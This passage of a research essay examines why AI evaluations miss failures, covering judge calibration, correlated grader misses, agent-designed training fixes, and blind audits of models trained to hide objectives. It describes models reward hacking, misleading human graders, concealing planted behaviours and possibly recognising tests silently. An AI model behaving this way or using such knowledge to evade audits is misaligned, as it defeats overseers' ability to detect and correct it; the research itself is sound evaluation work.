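When human labels are scarce, a developer can get a steadier estimate of the failure rate by ruling out implausible error rates for the judge. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use a small human-labelled set to limit the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. They then look for the failure rate, and the judge error rates within those limits, that best fit both the human labels and a much larger set of answers that only the judge has graded. For example, if people found 20 failures and the judge had marked 5 of them, their usual rule would limit the judge's sensitivity to between roughly 17% and 38%.

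In their experiments, the limits reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9%, and setting separate limits for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels. However, wrong limits can bias the estimate. Shen and colleagues show that in a simplified version of the method, which fixes the error rates at single values, the bias remains however much data the developer collects.

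A cruder calculation shows how much the estimated failure rate depends on the lower limit for sensitivity. Suppose an evaluator marks 2% of answers as failures and raises no false alarms. If its sensitivity is at least 10%, the true failure rate is at most 20%. If its sensitivity could be arbitrarily low, almost any higher failure rate is possible. Shen and colleagues get their lower limit from people they treat as always right, so it covers only failures those people can recognise. Somebody else has to supply a limit for the failures they can't.

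### A fix that changes the kind of failure left

Suppose a model has two kinds of failure, and no answer contains both. The evaluator notices 90% of visible failures, which occur in 10% of answers, and 2% of hidden failures, which occur in 5% of answers. It never marks a good answer as a failure.

Developers train a fix that reduces visible failures to 0.5%. As argued earlier, the fix might leave hidden failures unchanged or increase them, and the table shows both possibilities.

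| | Before the fix | After, if hidden failures stay the same | After, if hidden failures double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failures | 10% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Hidden failures | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| True total | 15% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| Measured rate | 9.1% | 0.55% | 0.65% |
| Average sensitivity | 61% | 10% | 6% |

The measured rate falls by at least 93% in both cases, while the true total falls by 63% in one and 30% in the other. The fix helps in both, but far less than the developers would conclude from the test. If hidden failures tripled to 15%, the model would be slightly worse than before the fix, and the measured rate would still be only 0.75%.

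A test of 3,000 cases is too small to reliably distinguish a measured rate of 0.55% from one of 0.65%. These rates amount to about 16 or 17 marks and 19 or 20 marks, and chance alone typically moves such a count by about 4 in either direction. Even if a larger test separated the rates, the developers would not know what the difference meant, because a rate of 0.65% could just as well come from a few more visible failures.

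The last row of the table matters for the Rogan–Gladen correction, which depends on the evaluator's sensitivity. The evaluator still detects each kind of failure as well as before, but the fix has removed most of the failures it was good at detecting, so its average sensitivity falls from 61% to 10% or 6%. If the developers reuse the sensitivity from before the fix, even if they measured it carefully, they will correct an observed failure rate of 0.55% to 0.9%, when the true rate is 5.5%.

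Lee and colleagues prove that their correction survives a change in the test cases if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right. Here the verdict also depends on how the answer is wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can be a problem in practice, using two models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice exam. On the biology questions, the difference s − f for one judge was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Fiedler found a case in which sharing one calibration between the models gave a confident result in favour of the worse one. Neither model was a fixed version of the other, but a developer who uses one calibration before and after a fix takes the same risk.

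Fresh calibration after every fix would avoid this, as long as whoever labels the new sample can recognise the hidden failures.

### What a second team adds

A second team can catch failures that the first misses, but usually fewer than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. If each team misses half of the failures, the two together will usually miss more than a quarter, even if they never speak to each other.

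Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen team misses a particular failure. Two teams chosen independently will both miss it with a chance of θ². Averaged over all the failures, the chance that both miss is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E means the average over the failures, so (E[θ])² is what we get by multiplying the two teams' average miss rates. Var(θ), the variance, measures how much the failures differ in how hard they are to spot. It is zero only if all of them are equally hard. Otherwise, the two teams will on average miss more of the same failures than multiplication predicts.

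Suppose there are 100 failures, 50 easy and 50 hard, and any team catches each easy one 90% of the time and each hard one 10% of the time. One team then finds about 45 easy failures and 5 hard ones, so E[θ] is 0.5. But two teams both miss an easy failure 1% of the time and a hard one 81% of the time. On average they both miss 41%, which is the 25% from multiplying their average miss rates plus 16% from the variance of θ. The second team therefore raises the number of known failures from about 50 to 59, rather than to the 75 the company might have hoped for.

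A team with different strengths would do much better. Suppose its members easily detect the failures that are hard for the first team and struggle with the ones that are easy for it, so they also find 50. For every failure, one team now has a 10% chance of missing it and the other a 90% chance, so both miss only 9%. Together they find 91. In general, the last term of the formula becomes the covariance of the two teams' chances of missing, which is negative when each team is good at finding the failures the other tends to miss. The business-plan company would therefore gain more from one accountant than from three more raters, even if the accountant were no better at spotting flattery overall.

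Jain and colleagues' judges had too little of this variety. Between 26% and 29% of the invalid feedback got past all 14 of them. If each judge had independently missed 85% of the invalid feedback, only about 10% would have got past them all. A majority vote caught only 19% of the invalid feedback, and rejecting feedback whenever four judges objected raised this to 31%.

### Programs that failed together

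The formula for two teams comes from software engineering. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions, and taking a majority vote. If the versions failed independently, a few would be enough to make the system very reliable.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separately written versions of a program generally would not fail independently. Their θ is the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on a given input. They compare running two versions on the same input to tossing two similar coins under a randomly chosen condition. Each coin has a 40% chance of tails under one condition and 60% under the other. Each lands tails half the time overall, but because the condition affects both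 coins, both land tails 26% of the time rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

A variance that adds one percentage point to a coin toss can matter a great deal when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, programs fail on an average of 2 in 10,000 inputs, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. Getting the chance of a wrong majority below one in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but in this example it takes seventeen. If some inputs cause more than half of programs to fail, adding versions makes a wrong majority on those inputs more likely.

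Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random acceptance tests.

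Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million further tests. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened only about 127 times. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

Using students from different universities did not prevent shared failures. One pair of programs, from opposite ends of the country, failed together 325 times. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several mistakes that others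 also made. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, which is what a varying θ means.

Their experiment also bears on a tempting shortcut in AI testing. Some engineers had proposed checking software without an answer key by running two versions and assuming the output was right whenever they agreed. A company does much the same when it treats agreement between two graders as proof that a grade is correct. Knight and Leveson needed an answer key themselves, so they used a 28th program that earlier researchers had tested on several million cases. They acknowledge that they would have missed a fault common to all 28 programs, though such a fault would only have strengthened their conclusion.

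They studied one small program written by students, and warn that the result may not extend to others. Grading a model's answers is also different work from writing geometry code, so the tenfold excess is weak evidence of how often two evaluators would miss the same failure. Estimating that requires evidence from real outside audits. The formula still applies, because it assumes only that the teams are independent draws from the same population and that some failures are harder to spot than others. Eckhardt and Lee's result is also an average over many possible pairs of teams, so a particular pair may overlap less. This is more likely if the teams work differently, as *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, a follow-up to Eckhardt and Lee, showed for programs written with different methods.

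### Estimating what neither team found

Two teams' results also seem to offer a way to estimate how many failures both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations with a method called capture–recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later catch some more. If half of the later catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of the population. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is the number in one catch times the number in the other, divided by the number in both. The method would appeal to a tester because it needs no answer key.

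In the example with 100 failures, each team found about 50, and 41 of these were found by both. The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. Since the teams have already found 59 different failures, the company would conclude that only 2 remain, when 41 actually do. The estimate is too low because both teams kept catching the easy failures, and a large overlap makes the search look nearly complete.

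No cleverer formula could recover the right total from these numbers alone. Here are three models that would all, on average, give the two teams the same results:

| Failures in the model | Found by one team only | Found by both | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61, each team catching any of them 82% of the time | 18 | 41 | 2 |
| 100, half easy and half hard, as above | 18 | 41 | 41 |
| 1,061, made up of the 61 in the first row and 1,000 that neither team can recognise | 18 | 41 | 1,002 |

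A third team would help separate the model with 61 failures from the one with 100, because its overlap with the other teams would differ slightly between the two. It would not reveal the 1,000 if its members could not recognise them either.

In *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, Link (2003) argued that adding more teams would not in general solve the problem, even if every failure were at least somewhat detectable. When some animals are harder to catch than others, populations of very different sizes can produce essentially the same data, even in very large samples.

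A later paper, Link (2004), *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, gives an example with six rounds of trapping. In one population, the animals' chances of capture in each round are spread evenly between about 1% and 76%. The other has three kinds of animal, with chances of about 16%, 45% and 69% per round. Every animal in either population has at least a 5% chance of being caught at least once. The two populations produce captures with exactly the same probabilities, but for every 100 animals caught, about 22 remain unseen in the first and 15 in the second. In another of Link's examples, with five rounds and almost identical data, the number unseen is 83 or 156.

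The captures show how often the researchers caught each animal they caught at least once. To estimate how many animals they never caught, they have to assume something about how catchability varies, and they may not be able to test that assumption with the data. A company that estimates its hidden failures from six teams' results has to make the same kind of assumption.

Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, replied that the total can be determined within commonly used families of distributions. Link accepts this, but objects that researchers rarely have grounds for choosing one family over another. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, show that one way of estimating the undetected fraction converges on the sharpest lower bound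 that the data allow. Ecologists want more than a lower bound, but a tester could use one to estimate the minimum number of failures that remain.

The Lincoln–Petersen estimate of 61 is a lower bound of this sort if both teams find the same failures hard. If the teams have the opposite strengths described earlier, each finds 50 failures but they have only 9 in common, so the estimate is 50 × 50 / 9, or about 278, although the model has only 100 failures. The company cannot rely on the estimate even as a minimum unless it knows how the teams' abilities are related.

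## Controlled experiments: what the held-out tests contained when a fix passed

How much passing a test proves depends on what the test contained, who decided the right answers and who graded. Chen and colleagues' August 2026 study describes all three in unusual detail for its AI agents' ten best fixes, all of which passed a held-out test.

### How the agents found their fixes

Five agents, each running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about half an hour and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. It repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours. A monitoring model rejected any method that took its training data from a stronger model or from a benchmark.

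Chen and colleagues report the share of the gap to a perfect score that a fix closes. If the untrained model scores 60% and the fixed model 90%, the fix closed 75% of the gap. They combine the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which drops to zero if any of them fails to improve. By this measure, the best fixes closed between 26% of the gap for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). These figures come from the benchmarks that the agents were optimising, not from the held-out ones.

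The researchers chose the ten failures and the benchmarks, but other research groups had written most of the questions and correct answers. This makes the test more independent than the one in the business-plan example, where the same three raters did everything. Some benchmarks compare the model's answer with a fixed key, some use a language-model judge, and some grade the transcript of a longer interaction.

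A held-out benchmark had to differ from the training benchmarks in at least one of three ways:

| What changed | Failures tested this way | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Power seeking, privacy violation | Unseen games from the same collection of text adventures |
| Domain | Sycophancy, jailbreaks, deception, hallucination, reward hacking, concealing uncertainty | A different dataset, on whether summaries match their sources |
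| Format, along with domain | Prompt injection, social bias | Malicious instructions aimed at an agent that uses tools |

The held-out test also had to test the same mechanism as the training benchmarks. Chen and colleagues use deception as an example. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction are failures with different mechanisms, so a fix for one may not fix the other. They wanted to know whether a fix works in new circumstances, so they left other mechanisms out. That is reasonable, but a fix can then pass the deception test and leave the model just as likely to lie on instruction.

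Chen and colleagues define sycophancy as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth, and their held-out benchmark tests for it with false premises and pushback over several turns. It might well catch an assistant that withdraws its criticism after three objections, but it would probably miss one that leaves a cash shortfall out of an otherwise accurate review, because that assistant hasn't agreed to anything false.

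### Did an objective benchmark decide?

Chen and colleagues write that in their study "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". This claim has some merit. The correct answers were set before the agents started, so an agent could not raise its score by describing its method persuasively. The study tested every fix on the same questions, and other researchers can run them again.

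But people chose the benchmarks and checked them by hand. Before admitting a benchmark, the researchers read roughly 25 of its examples and 25 answers from a model. The labels had to be accurate, and the answers had to show the target behaviour rather than a misunderstanding of the task. The benchmark also had to run within about half an hour and differ from the others for the same failure.

This inspection will catch a badly made benchmark, but it depends on what the inspectors can recognise. If a benchmark correctly marks an answer as deceptive for a reason they don't understand, the label will look wrong to them, and they may reject the benchmark. Labels that miss the same failures the inspectors miss will look right. Inspection therefore tends to favour benchmarks for failures that the inspectors can already see. Even for errors they can see, 25 examples is a small sample. By the formula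 for a clean test, finding no wrong labels among 25 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%.

The choice of models also limited the experiments to failures that the benchmarks already detected. The researchers used a model for a given failure only if it scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every benchmark for that failure, so that there was something to fix and room to measure the improvement.

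When a benchmark's original judge was too slow, Chen and colleagues replaced it with a stronger language model after checking that it reproduced the original grading. This keeps scores comparable with earlier work, but it also carries over the mistakes in the original grading. So I would call the benchmarks objective only in the sense that they treat every fix alike. They still depend on the decisions of the fallible people who wrote and selected the tests.

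Passing the study's check on general ability means less than it may seem to. A fix failed only if the trained model's whole 95% confidence interval lay below the untrained model's. All ten winning fixes lowered the score on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and all ten passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged. Any one of these drops could be noise, but a drop in all ten cases probably is not.

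### Fixes that improved only one benchmark

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents needed several benchmarks. They gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning fix closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, which the team had not optimised for, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. They conclude that the fix was specific to the surface features of one benchmark.

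Their chart also appears to show that this fix closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the main study's held-out benchmark for prompt injection. If so, the fix would have easily passed the official held-out test, and a developer who ran only that test would have missed what the researchers consider a failure of generalization. InjecAgent also has a different format, since it tests agents that use tools. This was a situation gap, because the two benchmarks that exposed the failure were public and the researchers could read their results.

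The researchers repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. Three teams of eight agents each optimised a different benchmark. In the three teams, the median agent's best fix closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the team's own benchmark. The researchers then tested each team's winning fix on three benchmarks the team had not optimised. For every team, the score rose on one of these benchmarks and fell on two, and the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

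A model can also score well on a jailbreak benchmark by refusing nearly everything. The researchers anticipated this and rejected fixes that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The rejected fixes closed 80.1% of the gap on one benchmark and 95.2% on another, while the accepted ones closed 28.6% and 43.1%. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum allowed was 58%. Without this check, the jailbreak scores would have favoured the fixes that made the model least useful. But researchers can only add such a check for a side effect they have thought of.

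### A conversation in place of a fixed test

Chen and colleagues next tried their fixes in open-ended conversations. They used Petri, an automated auditing tool in which one language model invents situations and talks to the model under test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the conversations and graded them, scoring each from 1 to 10 for the worst behaviour in it. For each failure, the researchers separately instructed the auditor to invent a fresh scenario that would bring out the behaviour the benchmarks already measured.

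The fixed models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, whether the conversations had one, three or five turns. Since the auditor was making up new situations, this is better evidence than another set of similar questions. How much better the models did varied a great deal, however:

| Failure | Gap closed on the optimised benchmarks | Audit score before | Audit score after | Gap closed in the audit |
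|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 79% | 8.7 | 2.1 | 86% |
| Deception | 82% | 7.5 | 5.7 | 28% |

The last column measures progress towards the best possible audit score, which is 1. It is not strictly comparable with the benchmark column, because the audit counts the worst moment in a conversation. Still, a developer who saw only the benchmarks would have thought the two fixes about equally successful. For deception, a method from the middle of the agents' rankings did as well in the audit as the winner. Benchmark gains beyond that method's score seem to have improved the audit score little or not at all.

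In one case, the benchmarks and the audit ranked two fixes differently. Chen and colleagues reran the search for a sycophancy fix, allowing only ideas that a judge rated as sufficiently novel. The new winner closed 34% of the gap on the benchmarks, compared with 23% for the original search at the same stage. But in the audit it did worse than the original winner and only slightly better than the untrained model.

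The audit found weaknesses that the benchmarks had missed, while looking for the same behaviour. But it could do little about a narrow definition of that behaviour. If the instructions describe deception as stating something false, an auditor that follows them is unlikely to look for misleading omissions, and a judge with a matching rubric is unlikely to penalise them.

A model might also recognise the audit as a test. In further experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues asked the judge to rate signs of this recognition from 1 to 10 and rejected fixes that raised the rating. The two open models they started from scored 1.000 and 1.002, so both showed little sign of it. But the judge could rate only what a model wrote, so a model that recognised the test without mentioning it would also have scored 1.

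### Failures with no benchmark

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures have no benchmark, either because they have only just appeared in the most capable models or because they seemed too minor in weaker ones. Without a benchmark, the agents have nothing to optimise. Anthropic's own summary of the study adds that the ten failures are narrow compared with those that matter in production, and that the researchers did not measure political bias, for example.

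A fix could even make an unmeasured failure worse. In the main experiments the agents worked on one failure at a time, and Chen and colleagues point out that another could emerge without affecting the score. They therefore ran two further searches, on models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, in which an audit scored ten failures together. Of 340 fixes for the smaller model, 135 worsened the score for harmful uplift (helping users to do harm), although nearly all of these changes were small enough to be noise. The best fixes generally improved all ten scores. This is reassuring about trade-offs between the ten failures, but it is much weaker evidence about failures the audit did not score.

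In the study's most striking result, Claude Sonnet 5 devised training for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, its best version had closed 65% of the gap in the audit, using about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had the full training, closed 72%. This comparison doesn't measure whether Anthropic's longer training also prevents failures outside the ten. Chen and colleagues therefore say that the finding does not directly apply to overall alignment.

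They suggest training a model on the failures of earlier generations to forecast which new failures a future system will have. They also propose a tool that would turn a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. The forecasting model would be trained on failures that people had eventually recognised, so it might anticipate new versions of those but would have little basis for predicting a kind that everybody had missed. The test-building tool could be used only after someone had noticed the failure.

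### Safe in chat, unsafe as an agent

Changing a test's format can matter more than changing its subject. In 2025 a team at Anthropic took a model that had learned to misbehave and gave it standard safety training, using human feedback on chat-style prompts. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) reports that the model then behaved well in chat-style tests but was still misaligned in agentic tasks, where a model acts through software tools.

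This model would have passed a held-out test made of new chat prompts, no matter how carefully the developers had kept those prompts out of training. The same team discovered the remaining problem by testing the model in another format. They easily recognised the misbehaviour once they had produced it, so a chat test would have missed it because it didn't cover the right situation, not because the team couldn't detect the failure.

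This result counts against the strong version of the argument, at least if that version implies that a team cannot find what its own first test missed. People often have abilities that a particular test doesn't use. But the result does support the narrower claim that a pass covers only the situations in the test.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* argues that when developers train a model in chat and then deploy it as an agent, they rely on its good behaviour carrying over both to new situations and to new scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it act. A held-out set of chat prompts tests only whether the behaviour carries over to new situations. Chen and colleagues describe just one of the ten held-out benchmarks in their main study, a test of prompt injection, as a move to an agentic setting.

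*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) tested a related fix, filtering the training data. It fine-tuned models on artificial records of agents at work, some of which came from prompting a model to act adversarially. The models were still misaligned when the harmful actions had been removed from the records before training. The paper suggests that the tendency may be spread through the rest of the data, perhaps in the agent's choice of tools or the order in which it used them, but does not show how. Like a grader, a filter for harmful actions acts only on what it can recognise.

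Standard benchmarks would not have revealed this. All the fine-tuned models deteriorated by similar amounts on four of them, which covered hazardous knowledge, gender bias, toxic language and truthfulness. Agentic tests did clearly separate the more misaligned models from the less misaligned ones.

### When human approval rose and correctness did not

In these experiments, the researchers could recognise the failure once it appeared. In an older experiment, graders sometimes saw a wrong answer and accepted it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on two tasks with known right answers, then asked people who didn't have those answers to grade the models' outputs.

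In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had already established the right answer. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, which the researchers counted as correct if it passed all the tests that came with the problem, 34 on average. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to grade each answer, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to grade each program. They graded each model's work on 250 questions per task, without knowing whether the work came from before or after the training.

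For the reading task Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. The general one had learned from preferences that users expressed on a public chatbot-comparison site, and the specific one from people's judgements of arguments about such passages. In programming they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that graders relied on a few simple tests of their own. Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments, but approval went up:

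| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns use only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so an easier or harder mix of questions cannot explain the change. The graders caught about 70% of the wrong programs before training and 52% after. With the specific reward for reading, their sensitivity fell from 59% to 35%. As in the earlier arithmetic, sensitivity fell because training had changed the errors.

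Graders spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain their mistakes. The model had never seen these tests in training. Even so, some of its wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests a grader wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one example, both models wrote incorrect programs. The trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's got past the grader. It was also harder to read, with nested loops and no separate functions, so the grader had to rely more on the tests.

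This experiment shows a grading gap more directly than the others here. Wen and colleagues could count the mistakes only because they had a better answer key. They did not vary the graders' skill, so we can't learn from it how much an expert or a longer time limit would have helped.

Later work has weakened the claim that ordinary training caused this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the passage, so they could judge whether an argument sounded convincing but could not check it against the passage. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each passage, which GPT-4o estimated was too little to determine the right answer in about 86–88% of cases. Since this setup gave the model little chance to learn to answer correctly, it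 is not surprising that it learned to be persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to 50%. When they put the missing-passage problems back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than one feature of the set-up.

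Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human grading or rerun the other two experiments. In the programming experiment, the training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of answers, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that the limited information was deliberate, since real graders often cannot check everything. Chandna and colleagues think a developer would treat these features as serious bugs, and they say the original paper never mentioned them.

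I think the criticism is right that the experiment is no longer good evidence of how often, or how strongly, ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It is still informative about training with a grader who cannot see the relevant facts. Whether by accident or design, the reading experiment rewarded arguments without checking them, and after this training, human graders who had the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers. The experiment resembles the human simulator in this respect, although nobody showed that the model had learned to predict what people would believe.

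*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) calls the earlier paper the closest previous result to its own subject, models that invent references. An answer with a fake citation looks the same as a properly sourced one until somebody looks up the source, and according to the 2026 paper, systems for collecting human preferences skip this time-consuming step. Checking a reference takes no special ability, so in this case a grading gap can occur just because nobody spends the time.

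### Why broad transfer still counts for something

A fix that works in several different settings is less likely to be a trick that suits only one of them. Chen and colleagues' results partly support this. Fixes that agents optimised on one jailbreak benchmark mostly failed to improve scores on the others. The main fixes, which agents optimised on several benchmarks, beat the untrained model on all ten held-out tests and in almost all the audits. They also worked when the researchers applied the same training to models up to 4.7 times larger.

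Suppose a developer thinks a fix is equally likely to be narrow or general. A general fix has a 95% chance of passing each new test, and a narrow fix has a 40% chance. If the fix passes four tests whose results are independent, the odds are about 32 to 1 that it is general. If the tests are so similar that a fix would pass all or none of them, the odds are only about 2.4 to 1. The InjecAgent result suggests that tests can be more alike than they look.

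But both figures compare a general fix with a narrow one. Extra passes cannot show whether a fix removes a failure everywhere or only where the evaluator can see it, just as they could not distinguish the honest model from the merely convincing one earlier.

Looking at how the fix works helps separate those two. The best human idea and the best agent's method for reducing deception both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it had without pressure. The target came from the model's own earlier answer, so the training did not depend on a grader noticing each lie. In the business-plan example, a company could train its assistant to give a plan's proud author the same review it would give if a stranger had written the plan. If the assistant mentions the cash shortfall only when it thinks a stranger wrote the plan, this training should make it tell the author too, even though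 none of the raters knows about the shortfall.

That is an exception to the argument that training puts no direct pressure on failures the evaluator cannot detect, but a limited one. If the assistant leaves out the cash shortfall in both reviews, the reviews already agree, so the training won't correct the omission. Chen and colleagues cite research which found that this method, called consistency training, can reinforce a model's existing bad tendencies. And their agents still used benchmark scores to choose among some 150 or more versions of a typical fix, so undetected failures could return at that stage.

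A more direct test would be to apply a fix for one mechanism and measure another that the agents had not optimised, such as lying on instruction after a fix for lying under pressure. Researchers can score both, so they could see how far the improvement spreads. If it usually spread a long way, that would give some reason to expect it to reach failures nobody can score. Chen and colleagues required held-out tests to share a mechanism, so their main results do not include this comparison.

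## Tests by other teams: what independence bought

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, one group of researchers chose the ten failures, approved the benchmarks and instructed the auditor. An obvious remedy is to have another team build the test. Outsiders wouldn't inherit the first team's blind spots, so the argument about held-out tests would fail at step 3, the assumption that the fix and the test are built with the same abilities and tools. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for using outside assessors.

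This reply is correct but incomplete. Outsiders have blind spots too, and a second test adds little if theirs mostly match the developer's. To measure what outsiders can find, researchers have planted faults in models and asked other people to look for them.

### A blind search for a hidden objective

The best-known example is a blind audit, an investigation by people who don't know what is wrong with the model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They wanted a model that would do whatever reward models rate highly, whether or not this helped the user, and would keep this objective secret. They trained it in three stages:

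1. The model learned from invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, such as giving higher ratings to answers that recommend films or recipes that include chocolate.
2. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting most of these biases in its answers.
3. A final round taught it not to reveal the objective under questioning.

The researchers left five biases out of the second stage. The model's training included text about these five but never rewarded the model for exploiting them. The model still exploited them when a prompt gave it the opportunity, so it had learned something more general than a list of rewarded habits. This was also a held-out test, and the researchers could detect the failure because they had invented the biases and knew what each one looked like.

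Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had learned it. Three of them could inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they used prompts meant to elicit the objective, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and did not find the objective.

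Access probably explains much of the difference, but the teams also had different members, and a single game can't separate the two effects. The successful teams also had an unusual advantage, because the training data included invented documents that described the biases in plain English. Anyone who found those documents was close to the answer. If a model learns to flatter from thousands of users' clicks, no document in its training data will explain that it flatters.

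Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model using the open Llama 3.3 70B. They reused the documents and again held back five biases, but replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The new model also exploited the held-back biases, and it was less likely to reveal its secret. In the original study, 1.2% of samples revealed information about the biases when the model was made to write the user's next message, and 11.4% did when it was made to continue a text about an assistant with strange habits. Both methods almost always failed on the new model. An automated questioner rarely got the new model to reveal the secret, even when the questioner already had that information. A team that can only prompt models might therefore find a fault in one model and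 miss the same fault in another.

Sheshadri and colleagues found an internal feature that was active when the new model exploited a bias. But they didn't run a blind game, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped an auditor.

### Fifty-six models with planted faults

One model can't show how auditing success varies with the fault and the training, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models covering 14 behaviours. Some defer to users who are wrong, some give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and some become drastically more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Each behaviour has four models, one for each combination of two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of teaching the model to conceal it. The auditor, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with each target, sometimes with an extra tool, then submitted ten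 guesses at the behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generated many varied pieces of text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents describing their behaviour. On the hardest models, which were trained on example conversations and given the stricter concealment training, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse. The model in the original game had learned about its biases from documents, so the three teams' success may be a poor guide to how well they would find faults that arise in other ways.

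The right method could still make a large difference. The auditor rarely discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers by chatting, presumably because it seldom claimed to be one of them. A tool that got the target to write users' messages closed this situation gap, because some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. With the tool, the auditor found the fault in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. In another case, summaries of conversations plainly described a model's growing cheerfulness, but the auditor mistook it for sycophancy.

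The main weakness of planted faults is that whoever plants them must already be able to describe them. Sheshadri and colleagues wrote a description of each behaviour, generated documents or conversations from it, and used a language model to check the auditor's guesses against it. The benchmark therefore measures how well an auditor detects faults that somebody can describe. It is useful for showing that one team can find what another has hidden, but it can't include a fault that everyone would overlook.

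The researchers left the original model's own quirks in place, and they acknowledge that an auditor may report a real problem they didn't plant. The benchmark counts such a run as a failure unless the auditor also guesses the planted behaviour. They also warn that faults from narrow training may be easier to find than faults that emerge more diffusely, so a developer who expected the same success rates on an ordinary model would probably be too optimistic.

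### Two developers test each other's models

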